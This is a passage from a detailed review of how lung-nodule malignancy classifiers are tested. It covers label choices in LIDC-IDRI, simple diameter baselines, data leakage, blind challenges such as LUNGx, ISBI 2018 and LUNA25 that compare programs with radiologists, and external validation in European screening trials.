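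Baltatzis and colleagues traced some of the differences to whether a study removed scans with slices thicker than 2.5 mm, which are unsuitable for screening under clinical guidelines, and whether it used the mean or the median. They applied both the mean and the median to their own version of the data and to the version that Local-Global's makers released, which kept the thick slices. The median gave 733 nodules in their own version and 848 in the Local-Global version, while the mean gave 1,010 and 1,137. Switching from the median to the mean therefore increased the number of test nodules by more than a third, and most of the added nodules were doubtful.

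### A diameter cut-off against neural networks

To measure how much this matters, the team ran ten methods with 10-fold cross-validation on two of these selections. The released Local-Global set has 848 nodules labelled by the median, and the team's own set has 1,010 nodules labelled by the mean.

The simplest method used no image and classified a nodule as malignant if its recorded diameter exceeded a cut-off, which the team chose to give the highest accuracy on the training data. A second method trained a small neural network to estimate the diameter from the image, then applied a cut-off to the estimate. The others were networks trained on the malignancy labels, the small and deliberately plain ShallowNet and the more elaborate Local-Global. The team trained both networks with and without augmentation (adding rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the nodules), and with and without curriculum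 by smoothing, which blurs a network's internal signals early in training and then gradually stops. The table shows seven of the ten methods, with sensitivity and specificity in brackets.

| Method | Median selection (848 nodules) | Mean selection (1,010 nodules) |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter cut-off | 85.0% (90.1 / 80.3) | 83.5% (69.6 / 94.6) |
| Network that estimates diameter | 84.4% (84.2 / 84.6) | 81.6% (69.0 / 91.8) |
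| ShallowNet | 85.7% (77.1 / 93.7) | 83.9% (74.9 / 91.1) |
| ShallowNet, augmented | 89.7% (86.0 / 93.2) | 84.4% (77.4 / 90.0) |
| ShallowNet, augmented and smoothed | 90.9% (89.4 / 92.3) | 82.4% (73.6 / 89.4) |
| Local-Global, augmented | 89.8% (90.2 / 88.2) | 82.6% (79.2 / 85.3) |
| Local-Global, augmented and smoothed | 90.9% (90.6 / 91.2) | 81.9% (70.1 / 91.4) |

On the median selection, the best networks beat the diameter cut-off by six points, or about 50 nodules. On the mean selection, the best network beat it by less than one point, or about nine nodules, a difference that could be due to chance, and most of the networks did worse than the cut-off.

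The smoothing technique raised accuracy in all four comparisons on the median selection and lowered it in all four on the mean selection. Baltatzis and colleagues point out that if they had reported only the median selection, they might have concluded that smoothing helps and that it outperforms earlier work.

Augmentation also helped mainly on the median selection. If augmented copies had leaked between folds, accuracy would probably have been close to 100% on both selections, as in the experiments on image-level splitting, so leakage is unlikely to explain the gain.

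The network that only estimated diameter came within about two points of the plain ShallowNet on both selections. Baltatzis and colleagues conclude that networks trained on these labels rely heavily on size and seem to miss other signs, such as texture and spiculation. The result suggests this but doesn't prove it, because two classifiers can reach similar accuracy in different ways. Such reliance would be unsurprising, though, since radiologists tend to rate large nodules as malignant and small ones as benign.

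Methods with similar accuracy made very different errors. On the mean selection, the diameter cut-off and the augmented Local-Global network were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. The cut-off caught about 314 of the 451 nodules labelled malignant and raised about 30 false alarms, while the network caught about 357 and raised about 82. A clinic more concerned about missed cancers than false alarms would prefer the network, even though the cut-off was slightly more accurate.

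The cut-off's sensitivity and specificity also changed between the selections, from 90% and 80% to 70% and 95%. The best cut-off was 7.2 mm for the median selection and 11.5 mm for the mean selection, partly because the two data sets defined diameter differently. In the model of two overlapping bell curves, both pairs of sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUC of about 0.93. Diameter may therefore have separated the two classes equally well in both selections, with only the cut-off's position on the ROC curve changing.

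None of the ten methods reached 95% sensitivity on either selection, because the goal of the comparison was accuracy. The results therefore don't show how many benign nodules any of them could rule out while missing few cancers.

### NoduleX and the easiest cases

Causey, Zhang and colleagues reported one of the highest scores on LIDC-IDRI, an AUC of about 0.99 for their NoduleX system, in *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* (2018). NoduleX combines a neural network with measurements of each nodule's size, shape and texture. The team tested it on a held-out fifth of the nodules instead of using cross-validation.

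The study started with 1,065 rated nodules and set up two tasks. The easier task counted nodules rated 1 as benign and those rated 4 or 5 as malignant, which left 520 nodules. The other task also counted nodules rated 2 as benign, which brought the total to 664.

| Task | AUC, network alone | AUC, with measurements | Sensitivity, with measurements | Specificity, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
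| Rating 1 against 4–5 | 0.974 | 0.993 | 94.2% | 96.2% |
| Ratings 1–2 against 4–5 | 0.938 | 0.971 | 87.9% | 98.5% |

Adding the nodules rated 2 lowered the AUC from 0.993 to 0.971 and the sensitivity by six points. Neither task included nodules rated 3, so the scores don't measure performance with these doubtful cases included.

The percentages are consistent with held-out sets of 104 and 132 nodules, half of them malignant. If so, a sensitivity of 87.9% means the model correctly identified 58 of 66 malignant nodules, and the usual formula gives a confidence interval of about 80% to 96%. The team also reported whichever model did best on the held-out nodules, which biases the scores upward somewhat.

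To check how hard the task was, Causey and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the measurements of just two nodules, one from each class, and tested it on all the others. They repeated this 200 times with different pairs. The average AUC was 0.91 for the easier task and 0.86 for the other, and they concluded that predicting these ratings is a relatively "easy" problem. This may be partly because the measurements relied on outlines that the radiologists had drawn, so the classifier's input already included some of the radiologists' judgement. The team acknowledged that a high rating does not necessarily mean a confirmed cancer, and left open whether the ratings predict what happens to patients.

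### Results on diagnosed nodules

Scores tend to be lower when the labels come from diagnoses rather than ratings. Causey and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used the diagnosed cases in LIDC-IDRI. One had an accuracy of 77.5%, a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 76.1%, and the other had an accuracy of 75%. They also cite a system that was 88.4% accurate on the ratings. A third study of diagnosed cases did better, recognising 82% of malignant and 93% of benign nodules in its best result, but its 565 nodules came from only 73 patients. Because the studies used different methods and small samples, the labels alone can't explain the gap.

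Testing one classifier on several data sets gives a fairer comparison, and a group at Duke University has done this twice. Tushar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducible Benchmarking for Lung Nodule Detection and Malignancy Classification*, trained a network on scans from Duke's screening programme. Tushar, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *NodMAISI*, a study of artificial CT scans as extra training data, also trained a network on real scans from LUNA25, which come from the NLST. The table gives the AUCs of both networks on four data sets.

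| Test data | Nodules in the data set | Share malignant | Source of labels | Network trained at Duke | Network trained on LUNA25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUNA16 (part of LIDC-IDRI) | 677 | 48% | Radiologists' ratings | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| LNDb | 589 | 13% | Radiologists' ratings | not reported | 0.73 |
| Duke screening | 2,487 | 11% | Tissue or follow-up | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LUNA25 | 6,163 | 9% | Tissue or follow-up | 0.80 | not tested separately |

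The network trained at Duke scored much higher on LIDC-IDRI nodules, which were not in its training data, than on new Duke patients, although classifiers normally do worse on data from other hospitals. An early version of the benchmark, *AI in Lung Health* (2024), gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.81 for the Duke result, which is based on only 33 malignant nodules, and 0.87 to 0.93 for the LUNA16 result. Three other models in that version also scored 0.11 to 0.16 higher on LUNA16 than on the Duke nodules.

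The labels are probably only part of the explanation. LNDb, a set of 294 scans from a screening population, also relies on radiologists' ratings, yet the network trained on LUNA25 scored only 0.73 there. The choice of nodules matters too. The 677 in LUNA16 were selected from more than 1,100 annotated nodules, while the Duke set includes all the nodules whose size or location required follow-up under the Lung-RADS rules.

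Other data sets with diagnosed nodules are now available. *Designing UNICORN* (2026) describes a benchmark of 533 nodules from 533 participants in a Danish screening trial. Pathologists confirmed the cancers from tissue, and the benign nodules come from people without lung cancer who had at least two years of follow-up scans. Using one nodule per participant also avoids related cases from the same person.

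Jian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Lung Nodule Dataset with Histopathology-based Cancer Type Annotation*, collected scans of 95 patients from a hospital in Linyi, China, all with confirmed or suspected lung cancer. They used clinical and pathological diagnoses to label 308 images as benign (103), adenocarcinoma (172) or squamous cell carcinoma (33). Ten standard networks classified between 54% and 65% of the test images correctly. Always answering "adenocarcinoma" would be right for 56% of the whole set, so several of the networks were barely better than that, if at all. These figures are not directly comparable with the 90% scores on LIDC-IDRI, because the training set was small and telling three classes apart is harder than telling benign from malignant. But they show that networks that do well on many other image tasks can struggle when the benign nodules look suspicious.

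### LUNA16 and the reuse of public scans

LUNA16 was a 2016 competition for nodule detectors, and many papers still use its data. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (2016) describes the competition, whose scans came from LIDC-IDRI. The organisers left out scans with thick slices, leaving 888 of the 1,018, and divided these into ten official folds for cross-validation.

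Specificity makes little sense for a detector because a scan has no fixed number of places without a nodule. The LUNA16 organisers count false alarms per scan instead. They measure sensitivity at seven settings, from one false alarm in every eight scans to eight per scan, and average the seven values. Only 67 of the annotated lesions have a diagnosis, so papers that use LUNA16 to test a classifier, including the Duke benchmark, rely on the radiologists' ratings.

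The official folds make comparisons fairer because every team uses the same split between training and test scans. But anyone can download the scans, so a developer could train on the test cases, perhaps without noticing. Topalis, Lemaréchal and colleagues (2026), in *LUCQUE*, raise this possibility for LIDC-IDRI, LUNA16 and the public NLST and Duke scans, but do not identify a nodule classifier that it affected.

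The risk that test patients also appear in the training data has grown as more developers start from networks that others have trained on a large mixture of public scans. Data sets with different names can also share patients. Testing a classifier on LUNA16 after training it on LIDC-IDRI reuses patients from the training data, and testing one trained on LUNA25 on other NLST scans would have the same problem unless its developers checked for shared patients.

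LUCQUE, a set of 1,678 screening scans from Québec, avoids the problem by keeping the scans on its own servers. Developers upload their programs, and the platform runs them and returns only the results. It can't yet test cancer diagnosis because the current version contains radiologists' Lung-RADS scores but no diagnoses. One radiologist outlined the nodules. The makers plan to add diagnostic results and more readers.

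### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers on LIDC-IDRI are much more careful than the older ones. Parveen and Zia split the data by patient and called their own cross-validated scores mildly optimistic. In *From Slices to Volumes*, Nazarov, Gharib and Zazoul (2026) kept indeterminate nodules, which are usually discarded, as a separate class. They classified their 2,654 nodules by the median of the available ratings, which gave 873 benign, 1,226 indeterminate and 555 malignant nodules.

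They divided the patients into training, validation and test groups and compared networks that received one slice, five neighbouring slices or a whole block of the scan. The five-slice network did best, with an accuracy of 69% on the three classes. Always answering "indeterminate" would have scored 47%. When they removed the indeterminate nodules and trained the same kind of network on the other two classes, accuracy rose to 87%, with an AUC of 0.92. The team stresses that this is not an improvement, because both the task and the test nodules had changed.

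The errors on the three classes are more informative than either accuracy:

| Radiologists' label | Test nodules | Called benign | Called indeterminate | Called malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 117 | 38 | 75 | 4 |
| Indeterminate | 187 | 8 | 171 | 8 |
| Malignant | 92 | 0 | 29 | 63 |

The network never classified a nodule as benign when the radiologists considered it malignant, but it classified only a third of the benign nodules correctly and put most of the rest in the middle category. This resembles the use of two thresholds. A two-class test that drops the middle ratings would hide how often the network's result was uncertain. Nazarov and colleagues state that their public records can't rule out that earlier looks at the test results influenced the final design. They also state that the five-slice result comes from a single training run.

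Narayanan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment*, treated each radiologist's rating as a separate case, which gave 3,918 cases from 742 patients. Splitting the data by patient kept all ratings of the same nodule together. The AUC was 0.55, close to guessing. Training the network to recognise spiculation and lobulation (a scalloped edge) as well did not clearly help. The network was very small, with about 70,000 adjustable parameters, and trained for only five passes through the data, so the result is weak evidence of how well classifiers can do on LIDC-IDRI. Narayanan dropped ratings of 3, as most studies do, but warned against assuming that this made the results more clinically reliable.

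Some studies that use a single database still report very high scores. In *Enhanced Pulmonary Nodule Detection and Classification Using Artificial Intelligence on LIDC-IDRI Data*, Salhi, Moussa and Ben Salah reported 98.4% accuracy, 98.7% sensitivity and 97.5% specificity. They used 10,496 slices from 82 patients and excluded nodules with a mean rating between 2.5 and 3.5.

That is an average of 128 slices per patient, far more than one nodule would appear on. Even a 30 mm nodule would span only about 67 slices if each were 0.45 mm thick, the thinnest in LIDC-IDRI. Some patients have several nodules, but the images probably also include copies or slices without a nodule. The team also balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial cases. The 98.4% is meaningful only if the team split the data by patient before creating those cases.

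The reported sensitivity, specificity and accuracy imply that about 99% of the "malignant" calls were right, but the paper gives 97.9%, perhaps because the team averaged this measure differently. Salhi and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one database and a fairly small training set, and they plan to test the program on other databases.

### What LIDC-IDRI is good for

LIDC-IDRI remains valuable despite these problems. It is free to download, and its scans come from several hospitals and many scanners, so it is more varied than a single hospital's archive. Of the five data sets that Topalis and colleagues compare, it is the only one in which several radiologists independently annotated the nodules. It includes their outlines of each nodule and their ratings of features such as spiculation, margin and texture. Researchers can use these to study disagreement between radiologists,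 to train programs that outline nodules, or to build classifiers that explain their scores. Parveen and Zia's network, for instance, predicts six of the rated features and calculates the risk of malignancy from those alone, so a doctor can correct a feature and see how the risk changes.

The ratings can also support training on diagnosed nodules, which are scarcer. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to classify tissue-confirmed nodules while also learning to outline LIDC-IDRI nodules and predict their ratings. They reported that this joint training improved its performance on the confirmed cases. The network learned partly from radiologists' ratings but was tested against diagnoses.

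Doubts about the labels matter less when methods are compared on the same nodules in the same folds. Parveen and Zia trained their network with and without a component that makes it ignore parts of the image, and the AUCs were 0.8425 and 0.8428. This is good evidence that the component did not reduce accuracy on this task, whatever the true diagnoses were. A small difference between methods may not hold for another selection of nodules, as the smoothing experiment showed. Baltatzis and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish the exact list of nodules they used and report the score of a simple diameter cut-off alongside their own.

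## Blind challenges against radiologists

Anyone who downloads LIDC-IDRI gets the labels along with the scans, so developers have to keep the test cases out of the design themselves. In a blind challenge, the organisers withhold the test labels. Every entrant scores the same cases for malignancy under the same rules, and the organisers calculate the AUCs. Entrants can't leave out difficult nodules or use the test labels to choose measurements.

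In several of these challenges, radiologists read the same cases as the programs. An AUC of 0.75 could reflect a weak program or a difficult set of nodules, and comparing it with the radiologists' results helps distinguish the two.

### LUNGx and matching by size

*LUNGx Challenge for computerized lung nodule classification* (Armato, Hadjiiski and colleagues, 2015) describes a challenge held in the winter of 2014–15. The organisers first released ten scans with diagnoses so that teams could check that their software read the files correctly. In January they released 60 more scans, with 73 marked nodules and no diagnoses, and gave teams 25 days to submit scores. All the scans came from the University of Chicago, and the diagnoses were based on pathology, follow-up scans or both.

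The results appeared in a second paper with the same main title, *LUNGx Challenge for computerized lung nodule classification* (2016). Of the 73 nodules, 37 were benign and 36 malignant. Programs from ten groups had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.68, and only three did significantly better than guessing. Six radiologists who read the same nodules had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.85, and three of them did significantly better than the best program.

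By the standard formula, a program that guesses on so few nodules would score between about 0.37 and 0.63 in 95% of tests, so chance could account for most of the programs' scores. The best program's 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.80.

Programs tested on LIDC-IDRI at about that time often scored around 0.9. LUNGx was harder, partly because it used real diagnoses instead of ratings and scans from a hospital that most entrants had not trained on. The organisers had also chosen benign and malignant nodules of similar size, without telling the entrants, to keep teams from doing well simply by measuring the nodules.

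The two-curve model gives an idea of how much matching nodules by size lowers the AUC. Suppose size alone separates benign from malignant nodules by 1.47 standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.85, and everything else in the image (texture, edges, shape) separates them by 1.09, for an AUC of 0.78. If the two kinds of information are independent, a program that uses both achieves a separation of √(1.47² + 1.09²), or 1.83, and an AUC of 0.90. With nodules matched by size, the first term disappears and the same program scores 0.78, while a diameter cut-off would score about 0.50.

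Antonissen and Venkadesh (2025) report a drop of this kind in the European screening test described earlier. Their neural network had an AUC of 0.90 on nodules of 5 to 15 mm, but 0.79 on a size-matched selection of 180 malignant and 360 benign nodules. The Brock model, whose scores follow size closely, had an AUC of 0.60 on the matched nodules. In AuntMinnieEurope's *CT analysis algorithm defines malignant lung nodules*, Anthony Reeves, who worked on size-balanced testing, said that earlier studies with AUCs of up to about 0.9 had overestimated the benefit to patients because their benign nodules were much smaller than their malignant ones. When Reeves's study accounted for size, its classifier was only modestly better than size alone.

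A size-matched test therefore measures how much a program adds beyond nodule size. It poorly predicts how many false alarms the program would raise in a clinic, where most benign nodules are small and easy to identify as benign.

Some LUNGx entrants also stretched the rules. Some groups trained on the ten calibration scans, which the organisers had not intended. Others asked local radiologists to outline or describe the test nodules, which the organisers accepted. One system that used radiologists' malignancy ratings was withdrawn. The teams could do all this because they had the test images on their own computers.

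The Cancer Imaging Archive now distributes the LUNGx scans with their answers, so the set no longer works as a blind test. *Computer-aided diagnosis of lung nodule using gradient tree boosting and Bayesian optimization* used the 73 test nodules and 26 cancers from another collection to develop and evaluate a new classifier. The other collection contributed no benign nodules, so the classifier could have learned to treat any peculiarity of that collection's scans as a sign of cancer.

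### Kaggle 2017: whole scans instead of nodules

The 2017 Data Science Bowl, a Kaggle competition with $1 million in prize money, was much larger. *Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction in Sequential CT Scans* (Balagurunathan, Beers and colleagues, 2021) reports that it attracted over 400 participants, who had about 1,600 cases for training and 200 scans for testing. The organisers ranked the programs by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the program gave to the true answer. Lower scores are better, and a program that gave every patient a 50% risk would score 0.69. The top ten scored between 0.399 and 0.444. A score of 0.40 means that the program gave the true answer a probability of about 67% on (geometric) average. Unlike AUC, log loss penalises badly calibrated risks.

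A follow-up study compared three of the top programs with 11 radiologists on 300 low-dose scans, 100 of them from patients with cancer. Pathologists had confirmed the cancers, and the other patients had at least two years of follow-up without a cancer diagnosis.

| Reader | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| grt123 | 0.877 | 0.842–0.910 |
| Julian de Wit and Daniel Hammack | 0.902 | 0.871–0.932 |
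| Aidence | 0.900 | 0.870–0.928 |
| Average of 11 radiologists | 0.917 | 0.889–0.945 |

Only grt123 was significantly worse than the radiologists. The other two may also have been slightly worse, since a test of this size could easily miss a true difference of 0.02. Half of the scans came from the competition in which these programs had earned their places, which may have slightly inflated their scores.

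These AUCs are much higher than those from LUNGx, but the task was different. The programs had to find the nodules in a whole scan as well as assess them, and they were scored by patient rather than by nodule. The two results therefore don't show how much programs improved between 2015 and 2017.

### ISBI 2018: two scans per patient

The next challenge, at the International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging (ISBI) in 2018, tested whether programs could use nodule growth. The organisers, Balagurunathan and colleagues, chose 100 NLST participants, half of them with cancer, and supplied two scans of each, taken about a year apart, with one nodule outlined. Teams got the diagnoses for 30 patients and submitted scores for the other 70. No radiologists took part in the comparison.

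Seventeen teams took part, and the 11 that submitted full reports had AUCs from 0.698 to 0.913. This range excludes the teams that withdrew or did not describe their methods, and their programs may well have been worse.

The organisers also calculated how well simple measurements would have done on the same 70 patients:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Diameter on the first scan | 0.694 |
| Volume on the first scan | 0.672 |
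| Diameter on the second scan | 0.824 |
| Volume on the second scan | 0.839 |
| Change in diameter | 0.76 |
| Change in volume | 0.866 |
| Best team | 0.913 |

Change in nodule volume alone performed better than most of the teams' methods. After correction for multiple comparisons, no team's result differed significantly from it or from any other team's, so 70 patients were too few to distinguish an AUC of 0.91 from one of 0.70.

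The best team's lead over volume change may also be partly luck. Each team could submit three sets of scores, and the organisers counted the best, whereas the volume measurement had only one attempt. The standard error of an AUC near 0.87 on 35 malignant and 35 benign nodules is about 0.044, so the best of three equally good, independent attempts would have an AUC about 0.04 too high on average. A team's three attempts usually resemble each other, so the gain from counting the best was probably smaller.

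The programs looked more useful at the ends of the ROC curve. At 95% sensitivity, the two best teams correctly classified 17 and 16 of the 35 benign nodules, compared with eight for volume change. With false positives limited to 5% of benign nodules, three teams each identified 25 of the 35 cancers, compared with 18 for volume change. The ranking changed with the threshold, and a team from the middle of the AUC table had the highest sensitivity when the organisers allowed only 1% false positives.

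The programs tended to misclassify the same nodules, labeling benign ones malignant if they had grown and cancers benign if they had stayed the same size or shrunk. They also did poorly on subsolid nodules, which look hazy rather than dense on a scan.

The organisers missed two data leaks. During training, a participant noticed that patients with benign nodules often had several nodules outlined, while patients with cancer nearly always had one, so a program could have based its diagnosis on the number of outlines. The organisers corrected and re-released the files. After the challenge, another participant discovered that 20 of the 70 test patients were already in the Kaggle data, which four of the five top teams had used for training.

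Removing the 20 patients did not significantly change the AUCs, but this is weak evidence because only 50 patients were left. The scores of teams with and without the Kaggle data changed by similar amounts, which is more reassuring. Balagurunathan and colleagues advise future organisers to trace where every test case has appeared before.

### LUNA25

LUNA25 was designed with several of these problems in mind. Teams submitted their programs in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The organisers, led by Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, ran the containers themselves without an internet connection, so entrants could not look at the test scans or ask a radiologist about them. LUNA25's *Rules* limited each team to 15 submissions during the development phase and two per week. Staff of the organising institutions could enter but not be ranked.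 Teams competing for prizes could train on other data only if they made those data public.

Peeters, Obreja and colleagues report the results of a challenge in *Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation* (2026). Teams had 555 malignant and 5,608 benign nodules for development, on 4,069 scans from the NLST. The test set had 156 malignant and 312 benign nodules, all between 5 and 15 mm and matched by size, on 463 scans from three European screening trials. The results therefore come from an external test on the size range that doctors find hardest.

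An abstract in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* describes the original plan for a hidden test set of 65 malignant and 818 benign nodules, all from the Danish screening trial, with no mention of size matching. The organisers' own program had an AUC of 0.91 on that set. The later test set has more than twice as many cancers, so it estimates sensitivity more precisely, and programs can gain far less from using nodule size.

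*Designing UNICORN* uses Danish nodules of all sizes without adding extra cancers, so it comes closer to the original plan. Its nodules resemble part of the LUNA25 test set, so good results on both would not be independent confirmation.

Some papers report LUNA25 results without using the hidden test set. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), for example, tests a classifier on a "LUNA25 test partition" of 581 nodules, which comes from the public data. The Duke network's AUC of 0.80 on LUNA25 is also for public nodules. Neither kind of score is comparable with those from the hidden set. The public nodules come from only 2,120 people, so such tests also need a patient-level split.

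### Sixty-five radiologists on 300 nodules

The organisers randomly chose 300 of the 468 test nodules, 100 malignant and 200 benign, for radiologists to read. According to LUNA25's *Reader Study*, readers saw one low-dose scan per nodule, along with the patient's age and sex and the nodule's volume and diameter. They gave each nodule a risk score from 0 to 100 and classed it as low risk (return to regular screening), intermediate risk (early repeat scan) or high risk (immediate follow-up, such as a PET/CT scan). The website lists 75 readers who finished, and the published comparison includes 65 of them.

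The winning program had an AUC of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.84), and the radiologists averaged 0.70 (0.65 to 0.74). Radboudumc's *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists* (2026) reports that a German start-up developed the program and that it outscored 62 of the 65 radiologists. The study protocol, *Benchmarking of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists for Lung Cancer Screening in CT*, had predicted only that the best program would be no worse than the average radiologist.

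To calculate sensitivity and specificity, Peeters and colleagues counted a nodule as positive if the radiologist called it intermediate or high risk. The program correctly classified 12% more malignant nodules than the radiologists at the same specificity, and raised 20% fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. These gains require different thresholds, so a clinic would get one or the other, or a smaller amount of each. For example, if the average radiologist flagged 80 of the 100 cancers and 100 of the 200 benign nodules, the program could flag about 90 cancers with the same 100 false alarms, or 80 cancers with 80 false alarms.

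The researchers set these thresholds to match the radiologists on the same 300 nodules. A clinic would have to choose its threshold beforehand, and the sensitivity in new patients can then differ widely from the target, as the earlier NLST examples showed.

Ruling out cancer is also difficult with an AUC of 0.78. In the two-curve model, that AUC gives a specificity of about 29% at 95% sensitivity, compared with 18% for an AUC of 0.70. The program would clear more nodules than the radiologists, but still fewer than a third of the benign ones.

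### Weighing the LUNA25 result

The organisers picked the winner by its AUC on the 468 test nodules, and the 300 nodules for the comparison with radiologists came from the same 468. This is a smaller version of the best-of-twenty problem. Suppose 20 programs entered, all with the same true AUC. The standard error on 468 nodules is about 0.024, so the best program's AUC would be about 0.045 too high on average if the programs' errors were independent, and about 0.03 too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Because the 300 nodules are a random sample of the 468, the winner's AUC on them would be too high by the same amount on average.

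Peeters and colleagues mention no safeguard against this in their abstract. The organisers could have chosen the winner on the 168 nodules that the radiologists did not read, but only 56 of those were cancers, so the choice would have been less reliable. An inflation of 0.03 would account for less than half of the 0.08 gap, and the inflation would be smaller if the winner really was better than its rivals. The program's lead is therefore probably real but somewhat overstated.

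The comparison is also between the best program and the average radiologist, which is reasonable if the question is what a typical hospital could gain. It does not show that the program is better than a specialist, and three of the 65 radiologists did at least as well as the program.

Radiologists also had less information than they would have at work, lacking, for instance, the patient's smoking history. All the scans were baseline scans, the first in a screening programme, so the comparison is fairly realistic for a first visit. In later rounds a radiologist can also see whether a nodule has grown. In the ISBI challenge, information about growth raised the AUC of a simple volume measurement from 0.67 to 0.87. Programs can use earlier scans too. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using AI with prior LDCT exams improves lung nodule assessment* describes a stable, benign nodule in a 78-year-old that one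 program rated high risk from a single scan, while a program that also had the earlier scan rated it low risk. LUNA25 can't show whether radiologists or programs gain more from an earlier scan.

Size matching may have affected the radiologists and the program differently. Radiologists learn to worry more about larger nodules, in line with guidelines. This helps them in a clinic, but not on a test set where the benign nodules are as large as the cancers. A program trained on the NLST nodules may also have learned to rely on size, but it can combine size with many other features and may depend on it less. The gap could therefore be smaller on an unmatched set, where both would do better.

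A third of the test nodules were malignant, compared with 9% of the public training nodules and 7% of those in the original Danish plan. If half of the "malignant" calls in the test were correct, only about one in seven would be correct at the Danish prevalence. Readers who see many cancers in a row may also become more likely to suspect the next nodule, which would change their sensitivity and specificity more than their AUC.

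The European scans date from 2004 to 2018, so the test provides little evidence about performance on images from the newest scanners. In its announcement, Radboudumc calls for prospective studies before hospitals use such systems routinely. According to the protocol, the study did not examine how radiologists work with a program.

### Sending the program to the scans

Organizers can't recall a challenge's test images once they have released them. Armato and colleagues considered a request that teams delete the images unenforceable. Developers can later train on these images by accident, as the overlap between the ISBI and Kaggle data shows. LUNA25 avoids this by using containers, and some researchers now run permanent platforms on the same principle, called model-to-data.

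LUCQUE, the Québec screening set that Topalis and colleagues released in November 2026, is hosted on such a platform, PARADIM. Developers need formal approval to upload a program and can export only combined results, not the output for each scan. The platform records every version of the data, program and output, so others can check which version produced a published score.

LUCQUE reflects ordinary screening more closely than a challenge set does. The annotating radiologist found no nodules or cysts in 872 of the 1,678 scans, and the median volume of the 1,776 nodules was 89 mm³, the volume of a sphere about 5.5 mm across. Testing on such scans would quickly reveal a program that flags too much. The data are less varied in other respects, because all the scans come from two hospitals, 92% of them from one, and each hospital used a single scanner model.

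The annotations are also uncertain. A first-year radiology resident who reread 51 of the scans found only 32 of the 61 nodules that the first radiologist had marked, and marked seven others. The first radiologist, rereading the same scans at least four months later, found 56 of 62 nodules again and marked 21 new ones. A detector that flags one of these disputed nodules could be right and still be penalized. LUCQUE still lacks diagnoses, so it can't yet be used to test a classifier's "malignant" calls.

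A platform for comparing commercial software has a similar gap, because it scores products by how well they agree with the consensus of an expert panel. An abstract in the European Society of Radiology's session describes the platform, which tests products on 560 withheld scans from 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN, a European screening trial, and converts their outputs to a common format.

Developers can overfit even to hidden scans if a platform returns a score after each upload, because they can submit many versions and keep the one that scored best by chance. LUNA25 limits this by allowing only 15 development submissions. On a permanent platform, a record of every upload would let reviewers see how many attempts came before the published one.

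## External tests in other hospitals and populations

Even a well-hidden test set covers only one group of patients. In an external test, such as LUNA25, researchers apply a finished model to patients from hospitals or screening programmes that supplied none of its training data. The model may rank the new nodules less accurately, which lowers its AUC. Or it may rank them as well as before but score them all too high or too low, so that a threshold chosen elsewhere no longer gives the intended sensitivity and specificity.

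### From American to European screening

Researchers have run several external tests of a neural network from Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen. Its developers trained it on 16,077 NLST nodules, 1,249 of them malignant. Its input is a 5 cm cube of the scan centred on the nodule.

Antonissen and Venkadesh tested a deep learning model of lung-nodule cancer risk on the first scans of 4,146 participants in Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian screening trials. RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025) reports the model's AUCs for cancers found within three different periods after the scan.

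| Test nodules | Cancers counted | Nijmegen network | Brock model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (180 malignant, 7,614 benign) | Within one year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All | Within two years | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All | Throughout screening | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5 to 15 mm (129 malignant, 2,086 benign) | Within one year | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5 to 15 mm | Within two years | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 5 to 15 mm | Throughout screening | 0.90 | 0.86 |
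| Matched by size (180 malignant, 360 benign) | Throughout screening | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Across all nodules, the network was hardly better than the formula. Nearly three quarters of the benign nodules were outside the 5 to 15 mm range, and most of those were probably tiny ones that both models easily rank correctly. The network's advantage appears among the indeterminate nodules and is largest where size does not distinguish cancers from benign nodules.

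Both models also did worse as the time limit grew, because cancers that doctors find later tend to look less suspicious on the first scan.

At 100% sensitivity for cancers diagnosed within one year, the network had a specificity of 68.1%, compared with 47.4% for the Brock model. That is about 665 false alarms instead of 1,097. RSNA's summary mentions no threshold fixed in advance, so the researchers probably set each model's threshold just below its lowest score for a one-year cancer. In one of RSNA's example images, a 6.8 mm adenocarcinoma scored 15.9% with the network and 1.2% with the Brock model. A single cancer like that, if doctors found it within the year, would lower the Brock threshold to about 1%. A stricter test would choose both thresholds on NLST patients, apply them unchanged to the Europeans, and count the missed cancers, of which there would probably be a few.

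The AUCs avoid this problem, and they are good evidence that the network's ranking carries over from American to European screening. But the two settings were much the same. The European participants had a median smoking history of 38 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for one year), and all their scans were low-dose screening scans, like those of the NLST.

Simple formulas have also performed well in screening programmes other than the ones they were developed in. González Maldonado, Delorme and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Prediction Models for Identifying Malignancy in Pulmonary Nodules*, compared several on 1,159 participants in a German screening trial. Models from the Canadian screening study that produced the Brock model had excellent AUCs and calibration, while models developed on hospital patients did worse.

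### From screening to hospital patients

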